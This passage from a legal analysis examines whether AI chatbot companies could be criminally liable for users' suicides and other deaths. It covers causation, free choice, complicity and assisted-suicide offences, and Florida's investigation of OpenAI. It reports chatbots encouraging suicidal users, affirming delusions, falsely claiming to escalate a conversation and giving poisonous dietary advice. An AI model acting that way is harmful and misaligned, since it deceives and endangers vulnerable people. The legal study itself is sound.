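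If these were two departments of one company, an English jury could add their failings together. Because they are separate companies, the CPS could charge both only if each was grossly at fault and contributed to the death. A jury might therefore acquit two moderately careless companies, although it would have convicted a single company that had made the same mistakes.

The documents exchanged between the companies could be decisive. If the developer warned customers not to use the model for long emotional conversations, most of the blame would shift to a deployer that ignored the warning. If the developer hid its test results, the deployer could plausibly claim it was deceived. In Canada, a contractor can be an organisation's representative, so if the developer was working as the deployer's contractor, prosecutors could try to combine the failings of both in a case against the deployer.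 They would still need to prove that a senior officer of the deployer was seriously at fault.

A partner with real power over a release is more exposed to criminal liability than one that only invests or supplies computers. The estate of Soelberg's mother accuses Microsoft of using such power to approve an unsafe release of ChatGPT. If prosecutors could prove an allegation like that, the obvious case against Microsoft would start from its own decision, and they would not need to attribute OpenAI's decisions to it.

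The executives who control a British subsidiary may work for its American parent. Under the official notes on section 250, neither job title nor even employment status settles whether someone is a senior manager, as Red Lion Chambers explains. A product head in California who effectively ran the subsidiary's chatbot business might therefore count as one of the subsidiary's senior managers. That would give prosecutors a defendant with a British office and perhaps some assets. But according to the CPS, a court setting a fine normally considers only the convicted company's own resources, unless it can properly take a linked organisation's resources into account. A fine for a subsidiary with a modest turnover might therefore be very small relative to its parent's resources.

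## Causation when the user's own act ends their life

Suppose prosecutors can prove that the hypothetical company, whose product head released a model despite a damning safety report, was grossly at fault. They would still have to prove that the user would not have died when he did if the company had behaved properly. They would also have to explain why the law should blame the company for something he did to himself.

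### Why a conversation before a death proves little

At the global suicide rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be expected to die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If they used ChatGPT every other day, about 36,000 would have used it on the day they died. Some would have told it how they felt, so thousands of sad transcripts would end shortly before a death even if the chatbot were harmless.

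If using the chatbot raised the risk of suicide by 10%, there would be 79,200 deaths a year, of which 7,200 would be extra. A death picked at random would have only a 9% chance of being an extra one. If users die at R times the normal rate, the share of their deaths that are extra is (R − 1) ÷ R. The rate would have to double for the share to reach 50%, which is why some American civil courts look for a doubled risk when a claimant relies on statistics. For the share to reach 95%, users would have to die at 20 times the normal rate, and nobody suggests that chatbots have an effect near that size.

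Averages can also mislead in the company's favor. If the chatbot talked 5,000 people a year out of suicide and contributed to the suicides of 3,000 others, total deaths would fall to 70,000. The company could truthfully tell a jury that its product saved lives on balance, even though it had contributed to 3,000 deaths. A court therefore cannot convict or acquit a company over one death on the basis of statistics about users in general.

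Prosecutors would need evidence that the chatbot changed what the particular user did, such as a plan that first appeared in its replies, or a reason for living that he gave up after the chatbot disputed it. If he wrote that he would wait until his sister's visit, and dropped the idea after the chatbot told him he owed her nothing, that exchange would be stronger evidence than months of gloomy conversation. The company would point to any previous attempt, and to anything suggesting that he had decided before he opened the app.

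### What research on chatbots and mental health can show

Studies published in 2025 and 2026 have done little to settle whether chatbots cause suicidal or delusional states. The best-designed was a four-week randomised trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of conversation and to text or voice. Those who used the chatbot most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how long to use it beyond a daily minimum, so people who were already lonely may have used it more. The trial did not measure suicidal thinking.

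Surveys have the same weakness. Roy Perlis and colleagues reported in 2026 that, among 20,847 American adults, those who used AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. The researchers questioned each person only once, so the survey cannot show whether AI use made people depressed or depressed people turned to AI.

Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 who appeared to have been harmed by using them, most often because the chatbots strengthened their delusions. That number may be too low, because doctors rarely ask about chatbots. It may also include patients who would have become equally ill without one. The study does show that clinicians are seeing the pattern that families describe in their lawsuits.

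Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) ran eight models through 16 scripted conversations in which a simulated user became steadily more delusional. The models often confirmed the delusion, and offered a safety message in only about a third of the turns that called for one. In separate experiments with 1,604 people, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that flattering AI replies about a personal conflict left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants were assigned their replies at random, so the flattery caused these changes, although feeling vindicated in a quarrel is far from psychosis.

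No one could ethically assign suicidal people to a harmful chatbot. Even a trial of ordinary users would need roughly 18 million people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting a 10% rise in suicides, because suicide is so rare. The companies have enough users for such a trial, but they usually don't learn which users have died. For the foreseeable future, an expert witness could probably tell a jury that a chatbot is capable of worsening a delusion or a suicidal crisis, but could not say how often this happens.

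### How sure a jury must be that proper care would have saved the user

A company's breach does not have to be the only or main cause of a death. According to the CPS, the test for corporate manslaughter is whether the breach made a "more than minimal contribution". A company therefore could not avoid liability by showing that the user had also lost his job and stopped taking his antidepressants. It also could not avoid liability by arguing that a healthier person would have survived. In *R v Blaue* (1975), a stabbed woman refused a blood transfusion because of her religion, and the Court of Appeal held that an attacker must take his victim as he finds her.

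However, the breach must have contributed to the death, and offering a chatbot is not itself a breach. The jury would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the company had offered the same chatbot and managed it properly. In the invented case, the safety team wanted six more weeks, and the user died two months after the release. Had the company waited, he might have been talking to a repaired model that gave him a crisis-line number and refused to endorse his plan. Prosecutors would have to make the jury sure that he would then have lived.

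The Court of Appeal showed how hard causation can be to prove in *Broughton*. Broughton's girlfriend, Louella Fletcher-Michie, fell fatally ill at a music festival. A medical expert thought she would have had a 90% chance of survival if help had reached her at 9.10 pm. The court quashed Broughton's conviction because, as 2 Hare Court recounts, this left a "realistic possibility that she would not have lived". Hancox, in *Causation in Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, highlights the court's comparison with an operation that carries a 10% risk of death. Doctor and patient could both call the chances of survival very good, but neither could be sure the patient would survive. According to Rasiah (2024), in *Causation in homicide*, the case lacked proof that Broughton's failure to get help was a significant cause of her death.

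Nothing a chatbot company might have done for a suicidal user comes close to a 90% success rate. One of the better-supported treatments for people at risk is a written safety plan with follow-up phone calls. In a study of 1,640 patients at American veterans' hospitals, published in 2018, about 3% of those who received it showed suicidal behaviour over the next six months, compared with about 5% of those who received usual care. Even if the programme caused the whole difference, it prevented fewer than half the cases. A crisis-line number on a screen is surely less effective. After *Broughton*, a prosecution in England based only on a missing crisis message or an unread alert would probably fail, even if the omission was disgraceful.

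Prosecutors could improve their position by relying on the rule that hastening a death counts as causing it. They would then need to prove that the user would otherwise have lived significantly longer, not that he would have recovered for good. Suicidal crises often pass. A 2002 review of 90 studies found that, nine years or more after hospital treatment for self-harm, somewhat over 5% of patients had died by suicide. That rate is far higher than in the general population, but most people who survive a crisis are still alive years later. Prosecutors would still find it difficult to prove that a particular user would have survived the crisis in which he died.

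A better approach is to attribute the death to something the chatbot wrote. If it told a hesitating user to go ahead, the jury can ask whether he would have killed himself that night without the reply, and infer the answer from his messages immediately before and after it. The jury then need not estimate how well crisis lines work. If the chatbot only supplied information, the company would argue that he could have found the same facts with a search engine. That argument is good if he was already determined to die, but weaker if he was still undecided and the search engine would have shown him a helpline first.

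Chatbots also allow an experiment that is impossible with a human adviser. If the company has kept the old model, experts can give it the same conversation 1,000 times, count the harmful replies, and repeat the test on a version with the safeguard repaired. If the number of harmful replies fell from 400 to 5, that would be strong evidence that the faulty safeguard caused the reply the user read, but it would not show how that reply affected him.

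### The victim's free choice in English law

English law may treat a victim's own decision as the sole legal cause of death, even when the defendant's conduct clearly contributed to it. In the leading case, *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The Court of Appeal upheld Kennedy's manslaughter conviction but asked the House of Lords when a supplier could be guilty if the user had freely taken the drug himself. The Lords answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never" (quoted by the Court of Appeal in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026)).

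The Lords reasoned that criminal law assumes free will. A person who makes a free, deliberate and informed decision starts a new chain of causation, and whatever led up to the decision becomes background. The Lords quoted the academic Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging someone to do a thing, or telling them it was their duty, might make them much more likely to do it but would not cause it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. On that view, even a chatbot that spent six weeks urging a healthy adult to die would not have caused his death.

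The same judgment makes exceptions for the young, people who are not fully responsible for their actions, and the vulnerable, and for cases of duress, necessity, deception and mistake. Almost every prosecution over a chatbot suicide in England would depend on showing that the user fell within one of these exceptions.

*Rebelo* is the most helpful case for prosecutors. Bernard Rebelo sold a toxic industrial chemical online as a slimming pill, knowing it could kill. One of his customers was Eloise Parry, a 21-year-old student with bulimia and a history of self-harm. Her doctor, social worker and friends warned her that the pills might be fatal. Two days before her death in April 2015, she told a friend that she wished she could stop but the "psychological desperation" was too hard to fight. Rebelo argued that she was an autonomous adult who had made a foolish choice.

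A jury convicted Rebelo in 2018, but the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had told jurors that a lack of mental capacity was enough to show that a choice was not free. Capacity, the legal test of whether someone can understand, weigh and communicate a decision, is relevant to autonomy but is not the same thing. A second jury convicted him in 2020, and in *Regina v Rebelo* (2021) the Court of Appeal upheld that verdict and his seven-year sentence. The court explained that a "fully free, voluntary and informed" decision depended on Parry's ability to assess the risk and understand the consequences of taking something so toxic. If her decision was free in that sense, or might have been, Rebelo had only set the scene for it and the jury had to acquit him.

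A chatbot case can resemble Parry's in that a business profits from a vulnerable person's compulsion and knows the product is dangerous for people like her, and the warnings she receives do not free her from the compulsion. However, Parry wanted to be thin and did not intend to die, whereas a user who intends to die usually fully understands that the act will be fatal.

In *R v Wallace* (2018), the victim did intend to die. Berlinah Wallace threw sulphuric acid over her former partner, Mark van Dongen, in Bristol in 2015. The attack left him paralysed and in constant pain that doctors could not relieve. In January 2017 Belgian doctors ended his life at his request, as Belgian law allows. The trial judge ruled that his request and the doctors' actions had broken the chain of causation. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a jury could find the attack was still a significant cause of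 his death because his choice was a response to the suffering it had inflicted. At the retrial the jury acquitted Wallace of murder and manslaughter but convicted her of throwing the acid. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be a user who killed himself to escape suffering the chatbot had caused. That is conceivable if the chatbot had convinced him that he was being hunted, but much harder to argue if he was already miserable and it merely agreed with him.

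Cases of suicide after domestic abuse raise the same issue without that kind of physical injury. In *R v Dhaliwal* (2006), a woman took her own life after years of abuse by her husband. The prosecution relied on psychological harm, but the Court of Appeal held that distress short of a recognised psychiatric illness was not "bodily harm", so there was no underlying crime to support a manslaughter charge. The court did suggest that violence against a fragile person might amount to manslaughter if it was proved to be a cause of her suicide. Corporate manslaughter needs no underlying assault, so a case against a chatbot company would avoid the obstacle in *Dhaliwal*, but the prosecution would still have to prove causation.

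Prosecutors have had mixed results since then. Nicholas Allen pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 2017 after stalking a former girlfriend until she killed herself, which left the causation argument untested. In 2025 a jury convicted Ryan Wellings of assaulting and controlling his partner but acquitted him of her manslaughter, although she had left a note blaming him for her death. Edwards's *Domestic abuse-induced suicide* reports that suicides following abuse now outnumber domestic homicides, so pressure for the law to change is unlikely to come from AI cases alone.

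The Supreme Court could have loosened the rule in 2026 but did not. Benjamin Field, a student in his twenties, pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old retired teacher, and persuaded him to change his will. Field secretly drugged Farquhar and tried to make him believe he was developing dementia. Farquhar died in October 2015 after consuming whisky and a prescribed sedative, and a jury convicted Field of murder. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021, reasoning that Farquhar could not have made an informed choice to drink with a man who secretly wanted him dead. In April 2026 a differently composed Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because that reasoning was inconsistent with *Kennedy*. It found no evidence that the deception had led Farquhar to drink the whisky.

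The Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the conviction could not stand, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. It held that *Kennedy* remained good law and that a decision to drink or take a drug is not legally uninformed merely because the supplier secretly intends it to be fatal. Field now faces a retrial.

A prosecutor trying to hold a chatbot company liable for an adult's suicide might argue that the user's decision was uninformed because he didn't know the company had trained its chatbot to please him and keep him as a customer. That argument will probably fail if even ignorance of a companion's wish to kill does not make a person's decision uninformed, which would make such companies harder to prosecute.

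Deception about the danger itself is different because it makes the person's decision uninformed. During Field's appeals, the judges discussed a weak swimmer who enters the water because a supposed friend has falsely promised to rescue him. He is wrong about how dangerous the swim is. ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it was escalating his conversation. If a chatbot falsely told a user that it had called for help, and he then took a risk that he expected to survive, it might have misled him in the same way as the swimmer.

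Prosecutors could also rely on *Reeves*, the civil case about a suicide in a police cell, in which the police argued that the prisoner's deliberate act had broken the chain of causation. The House of Lords rejected this because it would make no sense to impose a duty to prevent a particular act and then excuse every breach because the act had occurred. The recent trial of the London hospital trust is consistent with that reasoning, since the jury was allowed to consider manslaughter even though the patient had taken her own life. If a judge decided that a chatbot company had a duty to protect users from suicide, the company could hardly rely on suicide as the intervening act. But a court worried about *Kennedy* could refuse to recognise the duty.

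### Suicide and intervening acts in American law

American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that ended anyone else's responsibility, except where the defendant had broken the victim's will. In *Stephenson v. State* (1932), a leader of the Ku Klux Klan abducted and attacked a young woman, who attempted suicide while still in his power and later died. Indiana's highest court upheld his murder conviction because his treatment of her had made her mentally irresponsible for the act.

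In *People v. Duffy* (1992), New York's highest court held that a defendant who gave a drunk and suicidal 17-year-old the means to kill himself, and urged him on, could be guilty of reckless manslaughter. A Michigan appeal court had dismissed a murder charge on rather similar facts in *People v. Campbell* (1983), because the defendant's hope that his friend would die did not make the friend's suicide a murder.

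The Model Penal Code allows a homicide conviction for causing a suicide only if the defendant "purposely" caused it by force, duress or deception. Pennsylvania, for example, has a similar rule. Recklessness is not enough in a state that follows this provision, so a homicide charge against an AI company over a suicide would almost certainly fail before any argument about the transcripts. Prosecutors could still bring a case over an accidental death.

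The closest American precedent for killing someone with words is *Commonwealth v. Carter*. Michelle Carter was 17 and Conrad Roy 18 when he died in Massachusetts in July 2014. They lived some distance apart, and their relationship was mainly by text message and phone. Roy had struggled with depression and had attempted suicide before. Carter at first urged him to get treatment, but in his last weeks she encouraged him to die, answered his doubts about his family's grief, and complained when he put it off.

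On the night he died, Roy began the attempt but stopped because he was frightened. Carter, who was on the phone with him, told him to go back. He did, and she neither called for help nor told him to stop. Nobody recorded the call, and the main evidence of what she said was a message she sent to a friend about two months later.

The state's highest court allowed the case to go to trial in 2016. It rejected Carter's argument that words alone could not amount to manslaughter, and referred to a "systematic campaign of coercion". She chose to be tried by a judge without a jury, and he convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in June 2017. He did not find that the weeks of messages had caused the death. Roy had made his own preparations, but in the judge's view he ended the "chain of self-causation" when he stopped, and Carter's order to go back started another. The judge also found that, having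 put Roy in danger, she had a duty to try to save him. He sentenced her to two and a half years, with 15 months to serve and the rest suspended. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019, agreeing that she had overcome Roy's will at the moment when he wanted to live. The US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, which raised free speech grounds.

The judge's approach to timing is important for chatbot cases. Months of sympathetic agreement would not have been enough to convict Carter. A prosecutor would need a similar moment, when the user hesitated and the chatbot's reply led him to go ahead. The evidence might be better than it was against Carter, because the log would preserve the exact words and time of each message, but it may show just as clearly that no such moment occurred.

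Another Massachusetts case involved pressure over a longer period. Prosecutors charged Inyoung You with manslaughter after her boyfriend, Alexander Urtula, killed himself in 2019. They alleged that she had sent him more than 47,000 messages in two months, many of them telling him to die. She pleaded guilty in 2021 and received a suspended sentence, so no appeal court considered whether a campaign of messages without a final command is enough for manslaughter. Massachusetts also will not convict a company of manslaughter unless one of its employees is guilty, so a prosecutor there could not convict a company just by showing that its chatbot acted as Carter did.

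Where a user has killed someone else, the case of James and Jennifer Crumbley is more relevant. Their 15-year-old son murdered four students at Oxford High School in Michigan in November 2021, with a gun his father had bought four days earlier. On the morning of the shooting, teachers found his drawing of a gun and a bleeding figure, with a plea for help, and called his parents in. The parents did not mention the gun or take him home. Michigan's Court of Appeals held in 2023 that they could stand trial. Under Michigan law, an intervening crime breaks the chain of causation only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. The judges thought a jury could find that the shooting was reasonably foreseeable, though they stressed how unusual the facts were. Separate juries convicted both parents of involuntary manslaughter in 2024, and each received 10 to 15 years.

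The parents' son pleaded guilty to murder as an adult, so his full responsibility did not remove theirs. An English court would probably have been more sympathetic to their causation argument. In *Field*, the Court of Appeal repeated the principle that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, even if the act was foreseeable.

An AI company in a state like Michigan could not rely on the killer's free choice alone if it had seen a named target, a weapon and a date. But the Crumbleys had legal authority over a child living in their house and had given him access to the weapon, while a company can close an account or call the police. A jury would have to be sure that one of those steps would have prevented the killing, even though the user might have opened another account or the police might have found nothing to justify an arrest.

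### Adults, children, delusions and bad advice

Under these rules, the prosecution's case is weakest when the user is an adult who has decided to die, understands what that means and discusses it with a chatbot. In England, *Kennedy* presumably applies unless the user was so ill or so dominated that his decision was not free. Prosecutors could call psychiatrists to testify that severe depression distorts judgment. But researchers who interview the relatives of people who died by suicide have often concluded that around 90% of those who died had a mental disorder. These diagnoses are made after death and the figure may be too high, but if any disorder were enough, almost no suicide would count as a free choice. The courts seem unlikely to accept that, so the prosecution would need something more specific, such as a psychotic illness or a last-minute change of mind like Roy's.

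When the user is a child, their choice is a much smaller obstacle to proving causation. *Kennedy* exempts the young, although the judges set no age. A jury would have little difficulty deciding that a 13-year-old's decision to die was not that of a "fully informed and responsible adult", but a 17-year-old about to go to university would be a closer case. The company might say that it didn't know the user's age, which affects whether it was at fault but doesn't make the child's decision any freer. Factual causation remains just as difficult to prove, because a teenager in crisis usually has troubles at home or at school that the defence can point to.

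A deluded user may fall within the exceptions for mistake or for people who are not fully responsible, depending on the content of the delusion. If a chatbot convinces a man that he will not really die and will wake up inside a computer, his choice is uninformed because he does not understand the consequence of his act. The Belgian widow said that "Eliza" had convinced her husband that his death would help to save the planet. A man with that belief knows that he will die and is wrong only about what his death will achieve. After *Field*, a court might say that this mistake is not enough by itself, and prosecutors would have to argue that illness had left him unable to choose.

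The more severe the user's delusions were, the easier it is for the prosecution to show that his act was not free, but the easier it also is for the company to argue that his illness would have led to his death anyway. The prosecution would have its most convincing evidence if the user had no psychiatric history and his delusions first appeared in the transcript and grew there. The same problem arises when a deluded user kills a relative. If he was legally insane, his act may not break the chain of causation, but the jury must still be sure that he would not have killed without the chatbot's encouragement.

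The strongest case may be that of a user who had no wish to die and trusted advice that was wrong. In 2025, American doctors described a 60-year-old man who had wanted to cut salt from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced it with sodium bromide, which is poisonous if eaten regularly. He used it for three months, became paranoid and spent three weeks in hospital, but recovered. Had he died, nobody could have said he made the free and informed choice that *Kennedy* requires, because the bad advice had led him to believe the substance was safe to eat.

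A death of this kind avoids several other difficulties. The American rules about suicide don't apply to it, and the prosecution's account is familiar because it resembles a death caused by a careless pharmacist or a mislabelled bottle. The comparison with proper care is also easier, since the jury need only ask whether the user would have done the same thing without the chatbot's advice. The answer may be fairly plain from a chat log in which the user asks what to do, the chatbot tells him, and he reports having done it.

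A victim's choice to run some risk does not have to break the chain of causation either. In December 2022, Ibrahima Bah steered an unseaworthy dinghy across the English Channel, and several passengers who had chosen to board it drowned. *A sad case of manslaughter* discusses his conviction on four counts of gross negligence manslaughter. A patient who follows a chatbot's plan for giving up her medication has likewise accepted some danger without choosing to die.

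The company would still have a defence. Roughly 1 in 1,000 adults with epilepsy die suddenly and unexpectedly each year, so a patient like Bowen Wan might have died even on her full dose. Expert evidence would have to connect the change in medication with the death, and after *Broughton* it would not be enough to show that the change "very probably" caused it. The company could also show the jury every message in which its chatbot told the user to consult a doctor. Those messages would help the company considerably if the user had ignored the advice, but much less if the chatbot had also encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctor, as Wan's parents allege.

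Not every accident would meet the test for causation. If a chatbot invites a confused man to meet an imaginary woman and he falls while running for the train, factual causation is easy to prove, because he would not have been there without the invitation. But anyone in a hurry can fall, so a court might treat the fall as a coincidence rather than a result of the danger that made the chatbot unsafe.

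### Whether a chatbot can overpower a user's will

Companies would have a strong reply to any comparison with *Carter*. Michelle Carter was a person with a purpose, and the court upheld her conviction because she had used her hold over Roy to overcome his will. A chatbot has no purpose of its own and no stake in whether the user dies. It cannot be angry when he hesitates, and he can close the window whenever he likes. On this view, the chatbot echoes the user, and its replies grow darker because his messages do.

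Prosecutors could answer that causation concerns the effect on the victim, not the mind of whatever produced it. A trench has no mind, but it can collapse and bury a worker, and the fault lies with the people who failed to support its sides. Prosecutors would likewise blame the people who chose how to train the model.

There is good evidence that software can change people's minds even though it has no will of its own. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that additional training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive about political issues. So a developer's choices can alter how strongly its chatbot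 influences people. Neither study involved anyone in a suicidal crisis, and a person's wish to live is much harder to change than their opinion about a tax.

The comparison with a trench is also flawed because a collapsing trench kills the worker whatever he decides, whereas a suicidal user has to act. Blaming the designers instead of the chatbot answers the objection that the chatbot has no guilty mind, but the user's decision still comes between the design and the death. Prosecutors would have to show that the design had made that decision less than free, for example because the chatbot had been trained to agree with whatever a user believed, so that a man losing touch with reality heard only agreement. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, oppose blanket immunity for AI companies but see "many roadblocks" to holding anyone liable for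 what a model generates.

The argument that the chatbot only echoed the user is strongest when the user raised suicide first, kept returning to it and bypassed the safeguards. It is weakest when the user tried to change the subject or wrote that he wanted to live, and the chatbot steered him back to his plan. It also has almost no force when the user only wanted medical advice, because he asked for help and believed the answer without anyone having to overcome his will.

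## Complicity and assisted-suicide charges, and the Florida investigation of OpenAI

Prosecutors who cannot prove that a chatbot caused a death might instead charge the company with helping someone else cause it. If one person knowingly gives another a gun for a murder, English and American law treat both as murderers, and prosecutors don't have to show that the killer could not have found a gun elsewhere. The killer's free choice, a major obstacle in a manslaughter case, doesn't protect the helper, because complicity assumes that someone else chose to commit the crime.

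However, prosecutors have to prove more about the helper's state of mind. A company can commit manslaughter through appalling carelessness, but carelessness alone does not normally make anyone an accomplice. There must also be a crime to help with, such as Tristan Roberts's killing of his mother. Suicide has not been a crime in England since 1961 and is generally not one in the United States or Canada, so helping someone to die by suicide is usually punishable only where legislators have created a separate offence.

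### Helping with someone else's crime

In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), an English judge remarked that a man who sells a gun, knowing that the buyer means to commit murder, can be an accomplice even if he cares only about the money. The seller must know what the buyer intends, however. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and that foreseeing it is only evidence of that intention. DeepSeek's staff could presumably foresee that some user would ask about murder weapons, but this would not make the company an accomplice to the killing in north Wales.

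English law has another obstacle to convicting a company as an accomplice to murder. The only sentence for murder is life imprisonment, for accomplices as well as killers. Because a company cannot be imprisoned, lawyers have traditionally thought that it cannot be guilty of murder.

American law is often stricter about intention. Under the Model Penal Code, an accomplice must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in two civil cases. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub accused social media companies of aiding Islamic State by letting it use their services. The court rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group much like any other user. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it held that gun makers did not aid trafficking merely by knowing that some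 dealers sold to traffickers. An AI company would cite both decisions, but prosecutors could answer that Twitter mostly carried other people's posts, whereas ChatGPT composes a new reply to each user's question.

Some states require a lesser mental state than purpose. For criminal facilitation in New York, it is enough to believe that one is probably helping a person who intends to commit a crime. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a Californian court held that the owner of a telephone answering service did not join a conspiracy to commit a minor offence just by knowing that some of his customers were prostitutes, but it suggested that a supplier who knows about a very serious crime might be treated differently. Even under these rules, prosecutors would need to show that somebody at the company knew, or at least believed, that a particular user was planning a crime.

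Prosecutors can avoid this problem by charging defendants for their own negligence. Michigan prosecutors won manslaughter convictions against James and Jennifer Crumbley, the parents of the Oxford High School gunman, for gross negligence, and did not have to prove that the couple wanted to help their son commit murder.

### Encouraging or assisting suicide

In England and Wales, section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961 makes it an offence to do an act "capable of encouraging or assisting" suicide with that intention. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Nobody has to die or attempt suicide, and the defendant need not know who will receive the encouragement. The prosecution therefore avoids the argument about *Kennedy*, the heroin case that makes it hard to hold a defendant responsible for a death when an adult freely chose the act that caused it.

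Section 184 of the Online Safety Act 2023 created a similar offence for encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, with a maximum sentence of five years. Tyler Webb was the first person convicted of it, after using the Telegram messaging app to urge a vulnerable woman to injure herself and then to kill herself. Forbes Solicitors' *Encouraging self-harm online* (2025) compares his conduct with that of a chatbot on Nomi, a companion app. When a man testing the app claimed to feel low, the chatbot suggested suicide, and it encouraged him again when he hesitated. A second chatbot on the app did much the same within six prompts. It later sent him more encouragement after a new feature for unprompted messages was switched on.

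The man was never in danger, but that would not prevent a charge under section 2, because the words were clearly capable of encouraging suicide. The offence also requires intention, which is missing here. Forbes Solicitors argues that a company could be negligent if it released a system known to produce such replies without meaningful safeguards. That may be right for manslaughter, but negligence is not enough for either of these offences.

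| Offence | State of mind | Must someone die? | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales: Suicide Act, section 2 | Intention to encourage or assist suicide | No | 14 years |
| UK: Online Safety Act, section 184 | Intention to encourage or assist serious self-harm | No | 5 years |
| New York: manslaughter in the second degree | Intentionally causing or aiding a suicide | Yes | 15 years |
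| Florida: assisting self-murder | Deliberate assistance | Yes | 15 years |
| Canada: Criminal Code, section 241 | Intention, or possibly knowing disregard of a likely suicide | No | 14 years |

State assisted-suicide statutes differ in both coverage and penalties. California punishes anyone who deliberately "aids, advises, or encourages" a suicide. Florida's statute mentions only assistance, so a chatbot that expressed approval but gave no practical help might fall outside it. Massachusetts had no such statute when Conrad Roy died, so prosecutors charged Michelle Carter with manslaughter. The First Amendment also limits how far a state can punish encouragement alone.

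Canada may offer prosecutors the most flexible test. Its Criminal Code punishes anyone who counsels, abets or aids a suicide, whether or not the person dies. In *R v Hamilton* (2005), which concerned a man who sold instructions online for various crimes, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a person can be guilty of counselling a crime if they counsel it knowingly while aware of an unjustified risk that someone is likely to commit it as a result, even if they do not intend that anyone commit it. Suicide is not a crime, so a court might not apply *Hamilton* to it. If it did, prosecutors could rely on evidence that managers knew what their chatbot was advising and that users were likely to follow the advice.

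### Whether a company can intend what its model writes

The family of Zane Shamblin alleges that ChatGPT answered his final messages with "I'm not here to stop you" and "You're just ready." A friend who sent those words because he wanted Shamblin to die could be guilty of a serious offence in many places. OpenAI trained the model that allegedly produced them, but the company did not choose them, and it is very hard to believe that anyone there wanted him to die.

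A prosecutor could try to prove intention from the number of users affected. In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords held that a murder jury may find intention if death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from the defendant's act and he knew it. If 1 in 100,000 of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who reveal suicidal plans in a week received a reply encouraging them to die, that would be 12 people a week. A company that knew this could be virtually certain that its chatbot would encourage somebody to die, so a jury could perhaps find that the company intended the encouragement.

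The argument is ingenious but would probably fail. The publisher of a popular novel with a suicidal hero may also be practically certain that some reader will find encouragement in it, yet few people would call the publisher a criminal. In *Woollin*, a father threw his baby son onto a hard surface, so the danger was to a particular child and the harm was immediate. Courts are unlikely to infer an intention to encourage suicide from the operation of a product that nearly everyone uses for something else.

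The argument is stronger if the company knows about a specific fault. Suppose engineers discover that a companion character urges every user who mentions suicide to go ahead, and a manager leaves it running because it keeps people subscribed. The manager may not want anyone to die, but knows almost exactly what the character will write to the next suicidal user. In England, if a jury concluded from that knowledge that the manager had committed the section 2 offence, the offence could be attributed to the company under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

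The Crown Prosecution Service's policy on assisted suicide lists factors in favour of prosecution, which prosecutors consider only after deciding that they can prove the offence. Some of these factors could fit a chatbot company unusually well. They include the victim being under 18, and the suspect being paid, encouraging several people who don't know each other, or giving a stranger specific information through a website.

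Under Canadian law, a company can also be guilty if a senior officer knows that a "representative" is committing an offence and fails to take all reasonable measures to stop it. Using this rule against a chatbot's developer would probably fail, because the prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a chatbot can be a representative and can commit an offence.

### The Florida investigation

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba near the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded six other people. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, with two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty, according to the Associated Press' *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed* (2025). *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*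 (Schneider, 2026) reports that investigators believe he used the former service weapon of his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy.

His case file contains more than 200 AI messages, according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. The authorities say he asked ChatGPT how many victims it would take to attract media attention and when the student union would be busiest. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), from its later civil suit, alleges that ChatGPT answered such questions and, minutes before the attack, explained how his handgun worked. For several of these exchanges, the complaint cites a lawsuit by a victim's widow instead of the logs. Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026) differs slightly from the complaint, reporting that his last question was about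 a shotgun's safety mechanism.

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026 (Fabbro (2026), in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). On 21 April he announced a criminal investigation. Uthmeier, who was running for election that November, said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person.

The Florida Attorney General's Office summarised the legal theory in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime that someone then commits or attempts may be a principal, and is as responsible as the person who carried it out. Florida's standard jury instructions also require a "conscious intent" that the crime be committed. This is the hardest requirement, and the summary leaves it out.

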